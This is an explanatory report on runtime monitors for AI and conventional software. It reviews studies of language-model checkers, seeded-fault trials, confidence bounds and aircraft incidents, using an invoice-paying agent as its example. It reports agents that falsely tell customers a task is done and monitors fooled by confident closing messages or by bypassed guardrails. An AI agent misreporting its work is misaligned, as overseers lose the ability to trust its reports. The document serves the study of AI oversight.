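A behaviour monitor needs bounds, which are hard to state for many machine-learning components. The sorter may give either label, so a single label reveals little unless it conflicts with something else, such as a negative total. Some bounds also depend on circumstances, such as a vehicle's highest safe speed, which is lower in bad weather. Bloomfield and colleagues add that a model's output may jump after a tiny change in its input, which suggests that the output is unreliable. The monitor may not report the jump if both values are within bounds.

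A sequence of outputs is more informative. Kaakai and Raffi argue that a single wrong prediction seldom causes an accident in industrial systems, because engineers design them so that no single failure is enough. Even a model that is 99% accurate is wrong once in a hundred predictions. Persistent errors are more dangerous, since they leave more time for another component to fail as well. Kaakai and Raffi therefore propose monitoring over three timescales:

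- Present-time monitoring checks the current value against its bounds.
- Near-past monitoring examines a recent window of time. It could detect an output that swings back and forth without ever leaving its bounds.
- Near-future monitoring extends the current trend and raises an alarm if the output is about to leave its bounds.

If 5% of the company's documents are normally credit notes, a near-past monitor could count how many the sorter finds. Twenty documents in a row without a credit note are weak evidence of a fault, because that happens by chance 36% of the time. Two hundred in a row would happen by chance about once in 28,000 times, so the sorter has probably stopped recognising credit notes or the mix of documents has changed. But by then the company may have paid ten credit notes. A near-future monitor could track the brightness of the scans and warn that an ageing scanner lamp will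 soon make them too dark. When Kaakai and Raffi published their results, only the present-time monitor was ready for testing.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues offer a five-step framework to help builders decide where to put monitors. The builder defines the requirements, identifies the data paths where something could break them, chooses a monitor for each of those paths, tests the monitors, and keeps logs after release so that engineers can study the failures the monitors missed. A data path can be an input, an output or a result that one model passes to another. Monitoring every path for every requirement would take too many resources, so the builder covers only the paths where a requirement faces a credible threat.

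Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues illustrate their framework with a system that helps doctors diagnose heart disease from heart tracings, ultrasound images and patient records. Environment monitors check each source for unfamiliar or incomplete data. If the data look unfamiliar, a clinician makes the diagnosis instead. Another monitor looks up every suggested treatment in a database of side effects, an exact check that isn't possible for the diagnosis itself. They did not build or test this system, and they found no suitable monitor for several combinations of data and requirement, such as noisy audio or privacy in text. Their framework is most useful for finding where monitors are needed, including places where none exists yet.

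### Language models as checkers

The company's refusal emails are even harder to check, because neither a distance nor a set of bounds can show whether an email is accurate and fair. A second language model can read the email and judge it using only written instructions, and it can comment on almost anything. But its accuracy depends heavily on what it reads and on the kind of error, and it may make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

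*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested fault detection on 400 runs of a simulated customer-support desk. A script that always followed the procedure produced 100 clean runs. The other 300 each contained one planted mistake, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. An openly available model with 14 billion parameters read only the customer's request and the final reply, and flagged 61% of the faulty runs but also 33% of the clean ones.

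Much of the 61% did not come from detecting mistakes. Four of the six kinds of mistake left the reply unchanged, so the checker could not detect them, yet it flagged between 34% and 76% of each kind. Mohammadi compared the faulty runs with the same runs without the mistake and found that, for those four kinds, the checker flagged the fault-free runs just as often.

The same model did far better when it was given every step and instructions to check each one. It flagged 86% of the faulty runs, including all 200 in which the reply was unchanged, and none of the 100 clean runs. But it seldom checked the reply against the evidence. In 50 runs, the reply included one of four invented promises. The model flagged one of these, an apology with a voucher, in all 8 runs where it appeared, but flagged the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. A smaller model caught 99% of the mistakes but was useless because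 it flagged nearly every run (397 of 400), whether faulty or clean.

Planted mistakes may also be easier to find than natural ones. When a language model ran the desk itself, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs out of 60, and the step-by-step checker flagged only 6 of those 13. Zero false alarms in 100 clean runs is also consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, nearly half of all alarms would be false.

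Language models also have trouble recognising when an agent has not done what it says it has done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service runs from the successor to τ-bench. In 616 of them, the agent told the customer a task was complete when the database showed it was not. None of the five language models tested, under several sets of instructions, exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at separating these runs from real successes. Giving them the full task specification did not help. They tended to rate a run as complete if the agent's closing message sounded confident. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases reached about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data.

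Advani also reports that, when each method flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of the false claims and the best language model catches 13%. That comparison is misleading. The accompanying precision figures imply that false claims made up about 7% of the runs behind the classifier's result and about 45% of those behind the language model's. When 45% of runs contain false claims, flagging 10% of all runs can catch at most about 22% of the false claims. AUROC does not depend on how common false claims are, so it is the fairer measure, and the classifier still scores higher on it. But the classifier does not transfer well between airline and retail tasks. When it was trained on one and tested on the other, its AUROC was below 0.70 in both directions. The company would do better with an exact check that looks in the database for the promised refund.

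Stronger models find many errors in long documents. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in research papers. On 24 papers, GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors when it read each paper in one go, and 71.6% when a program fed it one passage at a time and kept a running summary. With the program, it found 85% of the errors in experimental design and analysis, but only 47% of small changes to formulas, such as a flipped sign. Six models together found 83.3% of the planted errors.

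These figures could be too low, because the models ran without their reasoning mode, or too high, because a language model wrote the planted errors and such models may find those kinds of error easily. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure false alarms on the papers, and pooling comments from six models can only increase their number. They released a public version of the program that ran on a different model. Users disliked 283 of its comments, and 109 of those (39%) appeared to describe a problem that did not exist.

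Tests on legal citations show the trade-off between misses and false alarms more directly. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models found nearly all the easy errors that researchers had introduced. The hard errors were citations to the right case but the wrong passage. Depending on the model, they found 36.5% to 60.6% of these in court opinions and 51.5% to 82.7% in lawyers' briefs, often accepting a passage merely because it was on the same topic. The two models that found the most hard errors in briefs raised more false alarms than Claude Opus 4.6. Opus had the lowest false-alarm rates (4.1% and 5.4%) but found fewer hard errors than two smaller models from the same company. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for most of the 22 models it tested as monitors of misbehaviour.

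Omissions are especially hard to detect. *JuICE* (2026) tested whether models could find cultural errors in text. The six best models found 36% to 72% of language errors, but only 19% to 31% of cases in which something culturally important was missing. A checker for the company's refusal emails may therefore notice a wrong amount but miss that the email doesn't explain how to appeal. A specific question, such as whether the email explains how to appeal, should be easier to answer than whether the email is good. The company still has to test the question on emails it knows are correct, because a checker that flags everything would catch every bad email without being able to tell good emails from bad ones.

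### Choosing a response

Bloomfield and colleagues list four recovery actions for a vehicle. The monitor can correct the vehicle's course by briefly overriding the controls, degrade its operation by reducing speed, halt it in a safe state from which it can resume, or abort the journey. They propose writing the monitors and these actions as conventional software so that engineers can test them in the usual ways.

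The invoice company could similarly correct a suspicious value automatically, let the agent prepare payments that a clerk must release, pause a single payment, or abort the day's payments and switch the agent off.

To correct an output, the monitor needs a better answer than the model's. If an invoice appears to be dated 4 September but arrives in April, swapping the day and month gives 9 April, which is probably right. But if the supplier did date the invoice 4 September, the correction introduces an error.

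An intervention can do harm even when the monitor is usually right. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) examines monitors that interrupt an agent when they predict that it will fail. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the monitor, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful tasks that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

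p × r − (1 − p) × d

so the monitor helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). If it rescues 30% of failures and spoils 10% of successes, it helps only when the agent fails more than 25% of the time. An agent that fails 20% of the time would do 2 percentage points worse with the monitor than without it. Even perfect prediction of failures raised success by only 4 to 8 points, because correcting an agent in the middle of a task can itself go wrong. For agents that are easily thrown off course, letting them finish several attempts and choosing the best one worked better.

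Pausing avoids this problem, but it helps only if the monitor pauses the right cases. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that withholds an agent's answer when the log looks wrong. One part of the monitor withheld 139 answers, of which 85% were wrong, compared with 56% of answers overall. Another part withheld 62 answers, of which only 24% were wrong, so choosing answers at random would have worked better. This second part searched for suspicious numbers but had matched list numbering and parts of dates.

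Bloomfield and colleagues describe two rates for judging such a monitor. The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs on which the model is wrong but confident enough to proceed. The remaining accuracy rate is the share on which it is right and confident enough to proceed. Both are needed because a system that always pauses has a remaining error rate of zero, but its remaining accuracy rate is also zero. On a set of German traffic signs, some methods kept the remaining error rate below 0.1% with a remaining accuracy rate above 80%.

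The right response also depends on how much harm a delay does and whether the action is reversible. A weak sign of trouble is enough to justify holding a payment for a day, because the delay does the company little harm, while money sent to the wrong account may never come back. Aborting the day's payments delays every supplier, so it should require stronger evidence, such as 200 documents without a credit note. Stopping a car in a motorway traffic lane is dangerous, so its monitor has to slow the car down and keep it moving until it reaches a safe place to stop.

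## Testing a monitor, and what trials have found

Before a monitor is allowed to hold payments or slow a car down, its builder needs to know how often it misses a failure and how often it raises a false alarm. Hidden faults are too rare and too hard to find to supply enough examples, so the builder puts faults into the system on purpose, a practice called seeding, and counts how many the monitor reports.

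### Running a trial

Suppose the invoice company wants to test its two date checks. One stops invoices that appear to be dated in the future, and the other stops invoices that appear too old. The second check needs an age limit, and the company can choose one in four steps:

1. It seeds faults. It takes invoices that arrived within ten days of their true date and swaps the day and month. Only 132 dates change when swapped, so it can try them all.
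2. It replays normal traffic. It runs 1,000 past invoices, which a clerk has checked, through the system with the bank connection switched off.
3. It counts the misses among the seeded faults and the false alarms among the checked invoices.
4. It repeats the count for several age limits and picks one.

| Age limit | Swapped dates missed, out of 132 | False alarms per 1,000 genuine invoices |
|---|---|---|
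| 21 days | 0 | 60 |
| 45 days | 11 (8%) | 8 |
| 75 days | 21 (16%) | 2 |

The false alarms in this table are invented, but the misses are calculated from the calendar. The first check catches the half of the swaps that produce a future date. Of the rest, a 45-day limit misses the eleven that make the invoice look 27 to 30 days older. A 75-day limit misses those and another ten that make it look 57 to 60 days older. A company that can accept false alarms on 1% of its invoices would choose 45 days. It should then measure the false-alarm rate again on new invoices, because it chose 45 days partly for its results on the first 1,000.

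The false-alarm rate carries over to daily use better than the miss rate. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, distinguish debug testing, which probes for defects, from operational testing, which uses the mix of inputs expected in service. Only operational testing gives a defensible estimate of reliability. Replaying normal traffic is operational testing, so the false-alarm rate should hold as long as the traffic stays similar. Seeding is closer to debug testing. Its 8% miss rate gives all 132 dates equal weight, but a supplier that sends one invoice a year, on 1 February, would get past the 45-day limit every time.

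Replayed traffic can also contain real faults that nobody has noticed, so someone has to investigate each alarm before counting it as false.

### How many trials are enough

The company can list every swapped date, but not every way in which its agent might pay the wrong account. It has to try a sample. Suppose it seeds 60 such faults and the monitor reports all of them. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of a perfect score in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

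(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a monitor misses no faults in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Sixty trials without a miss support a claim that the miss rate is below about 5%, and 300 support a claim that it is below about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and gave it for samples larger than 30.

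One miss in 60 trials raises the upper limit to 7.7%, and the company would then need 93 trials in total, with no more than one miss, to bring it back to 5%.

The trials also have to be independent. If the company tries 20 wrong account numbers on three copies of the same invoice, it has closer to 20 trials than 60. The limit applies only to the kind of fault the company sampled, so a test with 300 wrong account numbers doesn't measure how well the monitor handles duplicate payments.

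If the company audits 300 randomly chosen invoices and finds no failures, it can conclude that fewer than about 1% of invoices fail. But it can't estimate the share of failures that the monitor misses, because the sample contained no failures.

### Why seeded faults can be too easy

An engineer imitating the date fault might write code that always swaps day and month. Unlike the real parser, that code would crash on 25 April, and almost any monitor would detect the crash.

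Natella and Cotroneo (2013), in *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*, measured how common this problem is. They ran more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems, using a leading method of seeding faults in code. The systems' regression tests, which developers rerun after each change, consistently caught up to 72% of the seeded faults. Those faults were poor imitations of hidden ones, because developers would have fixed real faults like them before release.

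Faults that escape testing also tend to be in different code from those that testing catches. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,128 bugs that surfaced after release with the same number caught earlier in the same C, C++ and Java projects. The escaped bugs were concentrated in older code that developers had changed often, and in C and C++ they took longer to fix. A program sorted the bugs into the two groups using labels, report texts and the identity of the reporter, and a manual check found 12 mistakes in a sample of 400. Cotroneo and colleagues warn that tuning tools on bugs that testing catches creates survivorship bias, because the tools become good at catching those same bugs.

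One remedy is to discard any seeded fault that the existing tests catch. Another is to reintroduce real faults that once escaped testing, and *PyResBugs* (2025) collects such faults from Python programs. According to *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), how well a seeded fault represents real ones depends on the faulty code, its location, the conditions that activate it, its context and the way the system then fails. All this work concerns ordinary code, and seeded faults in a prompt or a trained model may differ from real ones in other ways. In the one direct comparison for an AI agent, which was small, Mohammadi's step-by-step checker caught most of the planted mistakes but fewer than half of those the agent made by itself.

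The mix of seeded faults can affect a trial's results more than the choice of monitor does. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) seeded ten types of fault in five multi-agent applications and collected 250 faulty runs and 25 clean ones. Five language models, ranging from one with 1.7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-v4-pro, read a log of each run and gave a ranked list of possible faults. The table shows how often the right answer was in the top three for some of the fault types, and how often the models recognised a clean run.

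| What happened in the run | Cases recognised, out of 25 (worst and best model) |
|---|---|
| A tool returned an error | 23 to 25 |
| A request to another agent timed out | 6 to 23 |
| The agent repeated the same tool call | 2 to 12 |
| A tool took 15 seconds longer than usual | 0 to 11 |
| A tool returned corrupted content | 0 to 5 |
| A guardrail approved a request it should have blocked | 0 or 1 |
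| Nothing went wrong | 1 to 24 |

For any of these models, a team could report a miss rate of 8% or less if it seeded only tool errors, but would report at least 96% if it seeded only bypassed guardrails. Naming a fault is harder than raising an alarm, so some of the wrong answers might still have been useful alarms. Those on bypassed guardrails would mostly not have been, because the models usually classed these cases as clean. Giving the models a fault-free run of the same task for comparison helped with some faults but not with bypassed guardrails, since an approval looks the same whether or not the guardrail should have given it.

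The smallest model found 24 of the 25 tool errors but recognised only one clean run, so its alarms did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. The model that did best on clean runs recognised 24 of 25, but with so few runs its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 18%. Results can also change from one day to the next. When Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-v4-pro again, its first choice differed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy hardly changed.

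Zhang and colleagues compared every faulty run with a clean one to confirm that the fault had changed the log as expected. Testers need this check because a seeded fault that never took effect would otherwise count as a miss. But the check also excludes faults that don't measurably change the log, and hidden faults may well be like this.

When the evidence appears also matters. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) seeded faults in 1,191 runs of airline and retail agents on τ-bench. In one type of fault, the booking tool drops a requested change but still returns "success". The agent could discover this by rereading the reservation, but it may first tell the customer that the flight has changed. In 44 runs, the agent relied on a seeded falsehood and evidence against it appeared at some point. That evidence came before the agent first used the affected fact in 17 runs and afterwards in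 the other 27.

He and colleagues were studying agents rather than monitors, but the problem is the same. In those 27 runs, a monitor that read only the agent's log would have had no evidence against the falsehood when it was first used. Counting those runs as ordinary misses would lead the builder to improve the detector, when the monitor needs to check the reservation directly. A trial should therefore record when the evidence became visible as well as whether the monitor raised an alarm.

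### Monitors on an unfinished audit agent

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested monitors on an early version of an agent for auditors. The agent's task includes looking for unrecorded liabilities, which are debts missing from a company's accounts. The researchers generated 120 bundles of ten documents, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements, for fictional manufacturers. Twenty bundles were clean, and each of the other 100 contained one seeded error. There were five subtypes:

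- a total that does not match
- a unit price that does not match
- a quantity that differs between documents
- supplier details that differ between documents
- dates in an inconsistent order

Each subtype had five bundles at each of four difficulty levels. The agent also processed a clean version of each of the 100 faulty bundles. There were 220 runs in total, 100 with an error and 120 without.

The agent had two known integration defects. It identified each document's type at the start but did not pass the type on, so the part that extracts data treated every document as an invoice. The part that compares documents received none. As a result, the agent never reported an error in any bundle.

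Eight monitors analysed the agent's logs after each run, using fixed rules or simple statistics and no language models. Most flagged values more than two standard deviations from the average.

| Kind of monitor | What it examined | Findings | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-run | The documents in one run | 10,136 | Almost all came from one check, which failed because the agent read every document as an invoice |
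| Cross-run | One run against the others | 97, in 41% of runs | Incomplete extraction or unusual timing, which Boston and colleagues attribute to the integration defects |
| Structural | Documents listed against documents processed | 220, one in every run | The test software had counted hidden files as documents |

The within-run check, which tests whether extracted data are grounded in the document, found a real defect. It produced 45.7 findings per run with a standard deviation of only 1.0, which suggests a cause unrelated to the documents' contents. The structural monitor's count varied even less, but the testbed caused its findings. The simulator listed 20 documents per bundle, ten of which were hidden files created by macOS. Boston and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, although elsewhere they describe the result as an integration gap in the agent.

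None of the monitors could detect the seeded errors. In the 100 pairs of runs, their findings looked the same whether or not the documents contained an error. Boston and colleagues had expected variation in the findings to separate the two groups. They attribute the result to integration defects that masked the errors. An agent that misreads every document reports the same problems for a correct invoice as for an incorrect one.

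The grounding check fired on all 100 runs that contained an error, which by the rule of three would put its miss rate below 3%. But it also fired on all 120 clean runs, so its alarms did not distinguish runs with errors from clean ones. A trial without clean runs would have made the check look reliable.

Masking may not fully explain the result, because the monitors measured properties such as completeness, confidence and timing, and did not check whether the amounts in the documents agreed. A program that multiplied quantity by unit price in the original files might have found some of the arithmetic errors despite both defects. The experiment is good evidence that these monitors could not detect errors in this agent, but weaker evidence that no monitor could. Boston and colleagues expect less masking when a defect affects only some inputs, such as long documents.

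One of the monitors may have been unable to fire. It looks for a timing value more than three standard deviations above the average for its run. No value in a group of n can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the group's average, and for ten documents that limit is 2.85. If the monitor applied the paper's formula to ten documents, no delay could have triggered it, however long. It reported nothing in 220 runs. Like Wu's empty checks, it would have seemed to work until someone seeded a fault.

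Boston and colleagues also sorted the 10,453 findings by severity, so that people would have to investigate only 243 of them. But 220 of those 243 came from the hidden files. The findings that pointed to the misread documents were rated less severe and went to automatic tracking, where no one would necessarily read them.

They advise installing monitors early, repairing the connections between components first, and looking for errors in individual documents afterwards. This seems sensible, but they tested only the first stage. They predict that the 45.7 findings per run will drop to nearly zero once the agent handles document types correctly, and that error detection will then become possible. They have not yet tested this prediction by repairing the agent and running it again.

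### Real bugs in an autopilot

Rife, Huang and Guyer (2019), in *Applying Sensor Integrity Concepts to Detect Intermittent Bugs in Aviation Software*, avoided the problem of easy seeded faults by using three real bugs from the records of ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. All three had escaped early testing, and none made the program crash. One commanded a large pitch movement when the aircraft stalled in a turn. Another made the aircraft fly away instead of circling, and the third kept the aircraft from levelling off after a climb.

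The monitor read some of the autopilot's variables at one instant and classified that snapshot as normal or faulty. Rife and colleagues simulated about 20 flights for each bug, with at least 3,000 snapshots per flight. They trained the monitor on half the flights and tested it on the rest, with the false-alarm rate set at 20%.

| Bug | Faulty snapshots detected, using 25 sensor and actuator variables | Using the best of ten random sets of 10 variables |
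|---|---|---|
| Pitch movement in a stall | 65% | 35% |
| Flying away instead of circling | 55% | 58% |
| Not levelling off | 99% | 98% |

All these rates are well above the 20% that a monitor would score by raising alarms at random. The monitor had therefore picked up real signs of each bug, even from variables chosen by chance. But it had trained on labelled examples of the same bug in the same flight condition, so the trial did not test whether it could detect a new bug. Rife and colleagues intended to train later versions on normal behaviour only. A monitor that raises a false alarm on one in five snapshots would also interrupt a healthy flight almost immediately.

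The larger benefit that Rife and colleagues describe comes from a model, not from these flights. They propose an aircraft with a large, ordinary autopilot and a small failsafe program that can only bring the aircraft to safety. The monitor switches to the failsafe when it detects a bug. For a disaster to happen, a dangerous bug must survive testing and the monitor must then miss it:

P(disaster) = P(bug survives testing) × P(monitor misses it)

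10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵

Without a monitor, testing alone would have to reach 10⁻⁹. With one, it has to reach only 10⁻⁴, a relaxation of five orders of magnitude. (Rife and colleagues leave the unit of time open.)

The calculation assumes that the failsafe has no bugs and that the monitor's readings follow a normal distribution, with or without a bug in the autopilot. To keep false alarms to about 4 in 10,000, the threshold has to lie about 3.5 standard deviations from the normal average. For the monitor to miss a bug only once in 100,000 times, the bug has to push the reading a further 4.3 standard deviations past the threshold. The monitor is therefore reliable only for disturbances of about eight standard deviations or more, and the autopilot has to cope safely with anything smaller. Rife and colleagues consider this a modest requirement, but they did not test whether an autopilot can meet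 it.

The prototype missed between 1% and 45% of faulty snapshots, far above the 0.001% miss rate that the model requires. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 300,000 independent trials without a miss. Rife and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype is far from aerospace standards, and suggest that better variables and longer time windows would improve it.

### Invariant checks on robots

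Monitors can also make testing more effective. *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, 2021) describes tests that fed unexpected inputs to the software of nine robots, drones and related systems. The researchers recorded the messages sent between each system's components in normal operation, then replayed them with some values altered. Testers who use this approach, called robustness testing, usually look for crashes. Zizyte and colleagues also checked invariants, conditions that must always hold, such as a speed limit.

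The testers found 75 bugs, and 38 of these broke an invariant. The clearest result comes from an unmanned ground vehicle, the only proprietary system with a concrete safety specification. Of its 27 bugs, 22 were found only because of an invariant check, and 11 of those needed a complex check, which takes account of the system's state or the order of events. In the other eight systems, 16 of 48 bugs broke an invariant. The written specification may explain much of the difference, since the testers had to work out the other systems' invariants from manuals and normal behaviour. But the systems also differed in many other ways, and for some of them the number of separate bugs is an estimate.

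Simple checks found serious problems. ArduPilot kept a drone's speed in each of two perpendicular directions below the limit, but the combined speed exceeded it, even with normal inputs. With a limit of 5 metres per second, for example, a drone moving at 4 in each direction is travelling at 5.7. In the ground vehicle, a check for unusually long gaps between messages led the testers to possible infinite loops. They also found that one robot's arm could hit the robot's own body. The developers received the report but did not fix the bug, and a later collision during use damaged the arm's gripper beyond repair.

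These numbers show how many bugs a crash detector would miss. They do not give the miss rate of the invariant checks, because nobody knows how many bugs broke no invariant and caused no crash. Zizyte and colleagues also do not report the number of false alarms.

### Three aircraft incidents

Airliner software is some of the most strictly tested in any industry, and it still fails occasionally. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) discusses three incidents as part of an argument for using monitors as evidence in certification. Investigators worked out what happened in these incidents, so we can ask what a monitor would have detected.

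On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth towards Kuala Lumpur. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007), the crew saw a low-airspeed warning at about 38,000 feet while another instrument showed the aircraft slipping fully to the right. The unit that supplies air and motion data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its software was written on the assumption that at most one could be faulty. The autopilot responded to what Rushby describes as essentially random inputs.

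Rushby considers it unworkable to monitor the assumption that no more than one accelerometer is faulty, because a system can't always tell which of its components are faulty. But a NASA record of the paper *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* describes one of the accelerometers as already known to be faulty. The software processed its data anyway, a flaw that had been present since the original version but that testing had not revealed. A narrower check, that the unit never uses data from a sensor it has marked as faulty, might therefore have worked. Rushby suggests learning the program's normal behaviour during testing and flagging departures from it. That might have caught the restart, but it would also flag harmless situations that the tests had left out.

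On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one engine some 11 hours after take-off, and a second engine began to fail a few minutes later. The second recovered when the pilots opened valves between the fuel tanks, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* (2007), and the aircraft landed in Amsterdam. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Air Accident Report 4/2007* (2007) found that there was no leak and enough fuel on board to reach London, but the fuel was in the wrong tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel transfers, and the one in charge had lost its connection to the pumps. It kept issuing correct commands that never reached them, and the backup systems stayed off because they would start only if both computers reported a failure.

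A monitor that checked each computer against its requirements would have found nothing wrong, because the requirements were at fault. Rushby proposes a rule for the whole aircraft: "the fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour". FlightGlobal reported that the automatic flow from the centre tank had stopped three hours into the flight. If the rule had applied to that tank's pumps, the alarm would have come about four hours into the flight, some seven hours before the first engine failed. The monitor would have had to observe the pumps rather than the commands, which looked correct. It would also have needed a trial on normal flights, because an aircraft with no fault may have periods when no fuel needs to move.

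In the third incident, the monitor itself caused the danger. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a violent upset. A check in the display system treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the check reset the system, and the pilots' displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

Replaying normal flights would not have revealed this problem, because an airliner in normal flight never rolls that fast. The check could have passed thousands of hours of replay without a false alarm. A trial also needs rare, genuine and dangerous cases, and the tester has to check what the monitor's response does in each. For the invoice company, such a case might be a supplier that has really changed banks and will stop deliveries if the next payment is late.

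### Which results come from live systems

None of these trials measured how many failures a monitor misses in an AI system in daily use. The three studies of AI agents all used testbeds: simulated airline and retail customers for He and colleagues, five demonstration applications for Zhang and colleagues, and synthetic audit documents for Boston and colleagues. Boston and colleagues say their results resemble what practitioners see in real deployments, but they report no data from deployments.

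The work on ArduPilot and the robots tested mostly conventional software, in simulation or on recorded messages. The three aircraft incidents happened in service, and the robot arm also broke in service, but the aircraft software was conventional too.

Accounts of failures in live AI systems, such as Wu's and Anthropic's, have so far covered only the failures that got past the existing checks. Nobody can calculate a miss rate without also knowing how many failures the checks caught, so the invoice company will have to measure its own miss rate.

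## What each monitor adds to the evaluation

An assessor has to measure each new monitor's miss rate and examine how the monitor interacts with the rest of the system, including any other monitors.

### Counting the interactions

Suppose the invoice system has four components: a reader that turns scans into text, the date parser, the language model that decides what to do, and the payment tool that sends instructions to the bank. A fault may lie in one component or in the way two of them work together. Among n components there are

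n(n − 1)/2

pairs, so four components have 6. The company now adds three monitors: the check for future dates, the check for dates that are too old and the check on account numbers. That makes seven components and 21 pairs. Of the 15 new pairs, 12 join a monitor to an original component and 3 join two monitors. Possible three-way interactions rise from 4 to 35. Each alarm can be on or off, so the three alarms have 2³ = 8 combinations, and the assessor needs to know what the system does in each.

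These counts are upper bounds, and a design with narrow interfaces rules out many of the pairs and combinations. The reader passes text to the parser and the model, the parser passes dates to the model, and the model sends requests to the payment tool. These connections account for 4 of the original 6 pairs. Each date check reads the parser's output and can stop the payment tool, which adds 4 pairs. The account check interacts only with the payment tool, which adds 1, for a total of 9 out of a possible 21. The two date alarms can't sound together, because no date is both in the future and too old, so only 6 of the 8 alarm combinations can occur. If every alarm has the same effect of holding the payment, there are only two outcomes to test.

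Monitors that change data are harder to assess. For example, the future-date check might correct dates by swapping day and month. An invoice dated 9 April arrives on 20 June, and the parser reads its date as 4 September. If the age check runs before the correction, the invoice passes because its date is still in the future. If the age check runs afterwards, the invoice fails a 45-day limit because it is 72 days old. The assessor therefore has to test the order of the checks as well as the checks themselves.

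A diagram of the interfaces can also leave out real connections. The account check relies on the supplier records, which the count omits because they are data. If the language model has permission to edit those records, it could write a wrong account number into them, and the check would approve the payment.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, connect this kind of growth with normal accident theory, which Charles Perrow set out in 1984. According to the theory, accidents are inevitable in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling, where trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. A monitor that can stop payments adds to both. If its server goes down, the company must either stop paying suppliers or pay them unchecked. The theory gives no way to calculate how much risk three monitors add, however. They also describe organisations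 that have run complex systems for long periods without a major accident. An accident that is inevitable in the long run may not happen within a system's working life. Similarly, the pair count is useful for finding interactions to test, but it doesn't measure how likely they are to fail.

### Combining the alarms

Someone must decide which combinations of alarms stop a payment. Zabolotnii (2026) argues in *Trust Is Not a Score* that an AI agent should act only if every mandatory check passes, and that a check with no result or an unknown one should be treated as a failure. Adding this third result to pass and fail raises the number of combinations for three checks from 8 to 27, but the rule is easy to assess because the agent may act in only one of them.

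The alternative is to give each alarm a weight and stop the action when the sum reaches a threshold. If the two date alarms weigh 0.3 each, the account alarm weighs 0.4, and the threshold is 0.6, a payment to the wrong account goes through if its date looks normal. Zabolotnii found this pattern in the introductory documentation of a company that sells evaluation tools. In the documentation's example, a message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's credentials adds only 0.38 to the sum, too little to trigger quarantine or even a review.

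Zabolotnii compared the two rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to write a file. With published example weights and a published threshold, the weighted sum let through 56 of the 63 faults that it should have blocked, and all 24 that needed a review. When he tuned the sum afterwards, it agreed with the stricter rule in every case. He also proved that if the alarms are either on or off and each sounds alone in at least one case, the two rules always agree exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any single alarm is then enough to reach the threshold. The 56 failures therefore came from the choice of weights and threshold, and a company that uses a sum can avoid them. But an assessor has to check that choice again whenever someone changes a weight or adds a monitor.

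### The work for each monitor

Even a monitor as simple as the 45-day age check needs several assessments. The assessor has to verify that its code counts days correctly across leap years, validate the 45-day limit on genuine invoices, confirm that an alarm stops the payment, and check that the alarm comes before the bank's daily deadline.

Evaluating a monitor based on machine learning can take more work than the company put into evaluating the model. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that testing a confidence measure will take more diverse data than the developers used to validate the model, and possibly more data overall. The assessor also needs evidence for the assumptions behind any mathematical guarantee.

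Bloomfield and colleagues also list doubts that an assessor might raise about a system with monitors, which they collected at workshops with specialists in defence and autonomous systems. They call these doubts defeaters because each is a reason a claim in a safety case might fail. The table gives most of them, with the proposed remedies and an example of how the invoice company could apply each remedy.

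| Doubt | Proposed remedy | Example for the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's code does not match its design, perhaps because of a bought-in library | Require more evidence from verification and validation | Test the date checks on leap days and at the turn of the year |
| Nobody has properly validated the confidence measure | Commission an independent review | Have an outsider compare the document sorter's confidence with its actual errors |
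| The check sometimes finishes too late | Simplify the check, and send an alert when it struggles to keep up | Send an alert if the account check takes more than a second |
| An overzealous or insensitive monitor makes the wider system unsafe | Analyse false alarms and misses for the whole system, and simulate it early | Simulate a week in which alarms hold one payment in ten |
| The system leaves its permitted conditions and nothing detects this | Define the conditions, test them and restrict operation | Accept only invoices in languages the team has tested |
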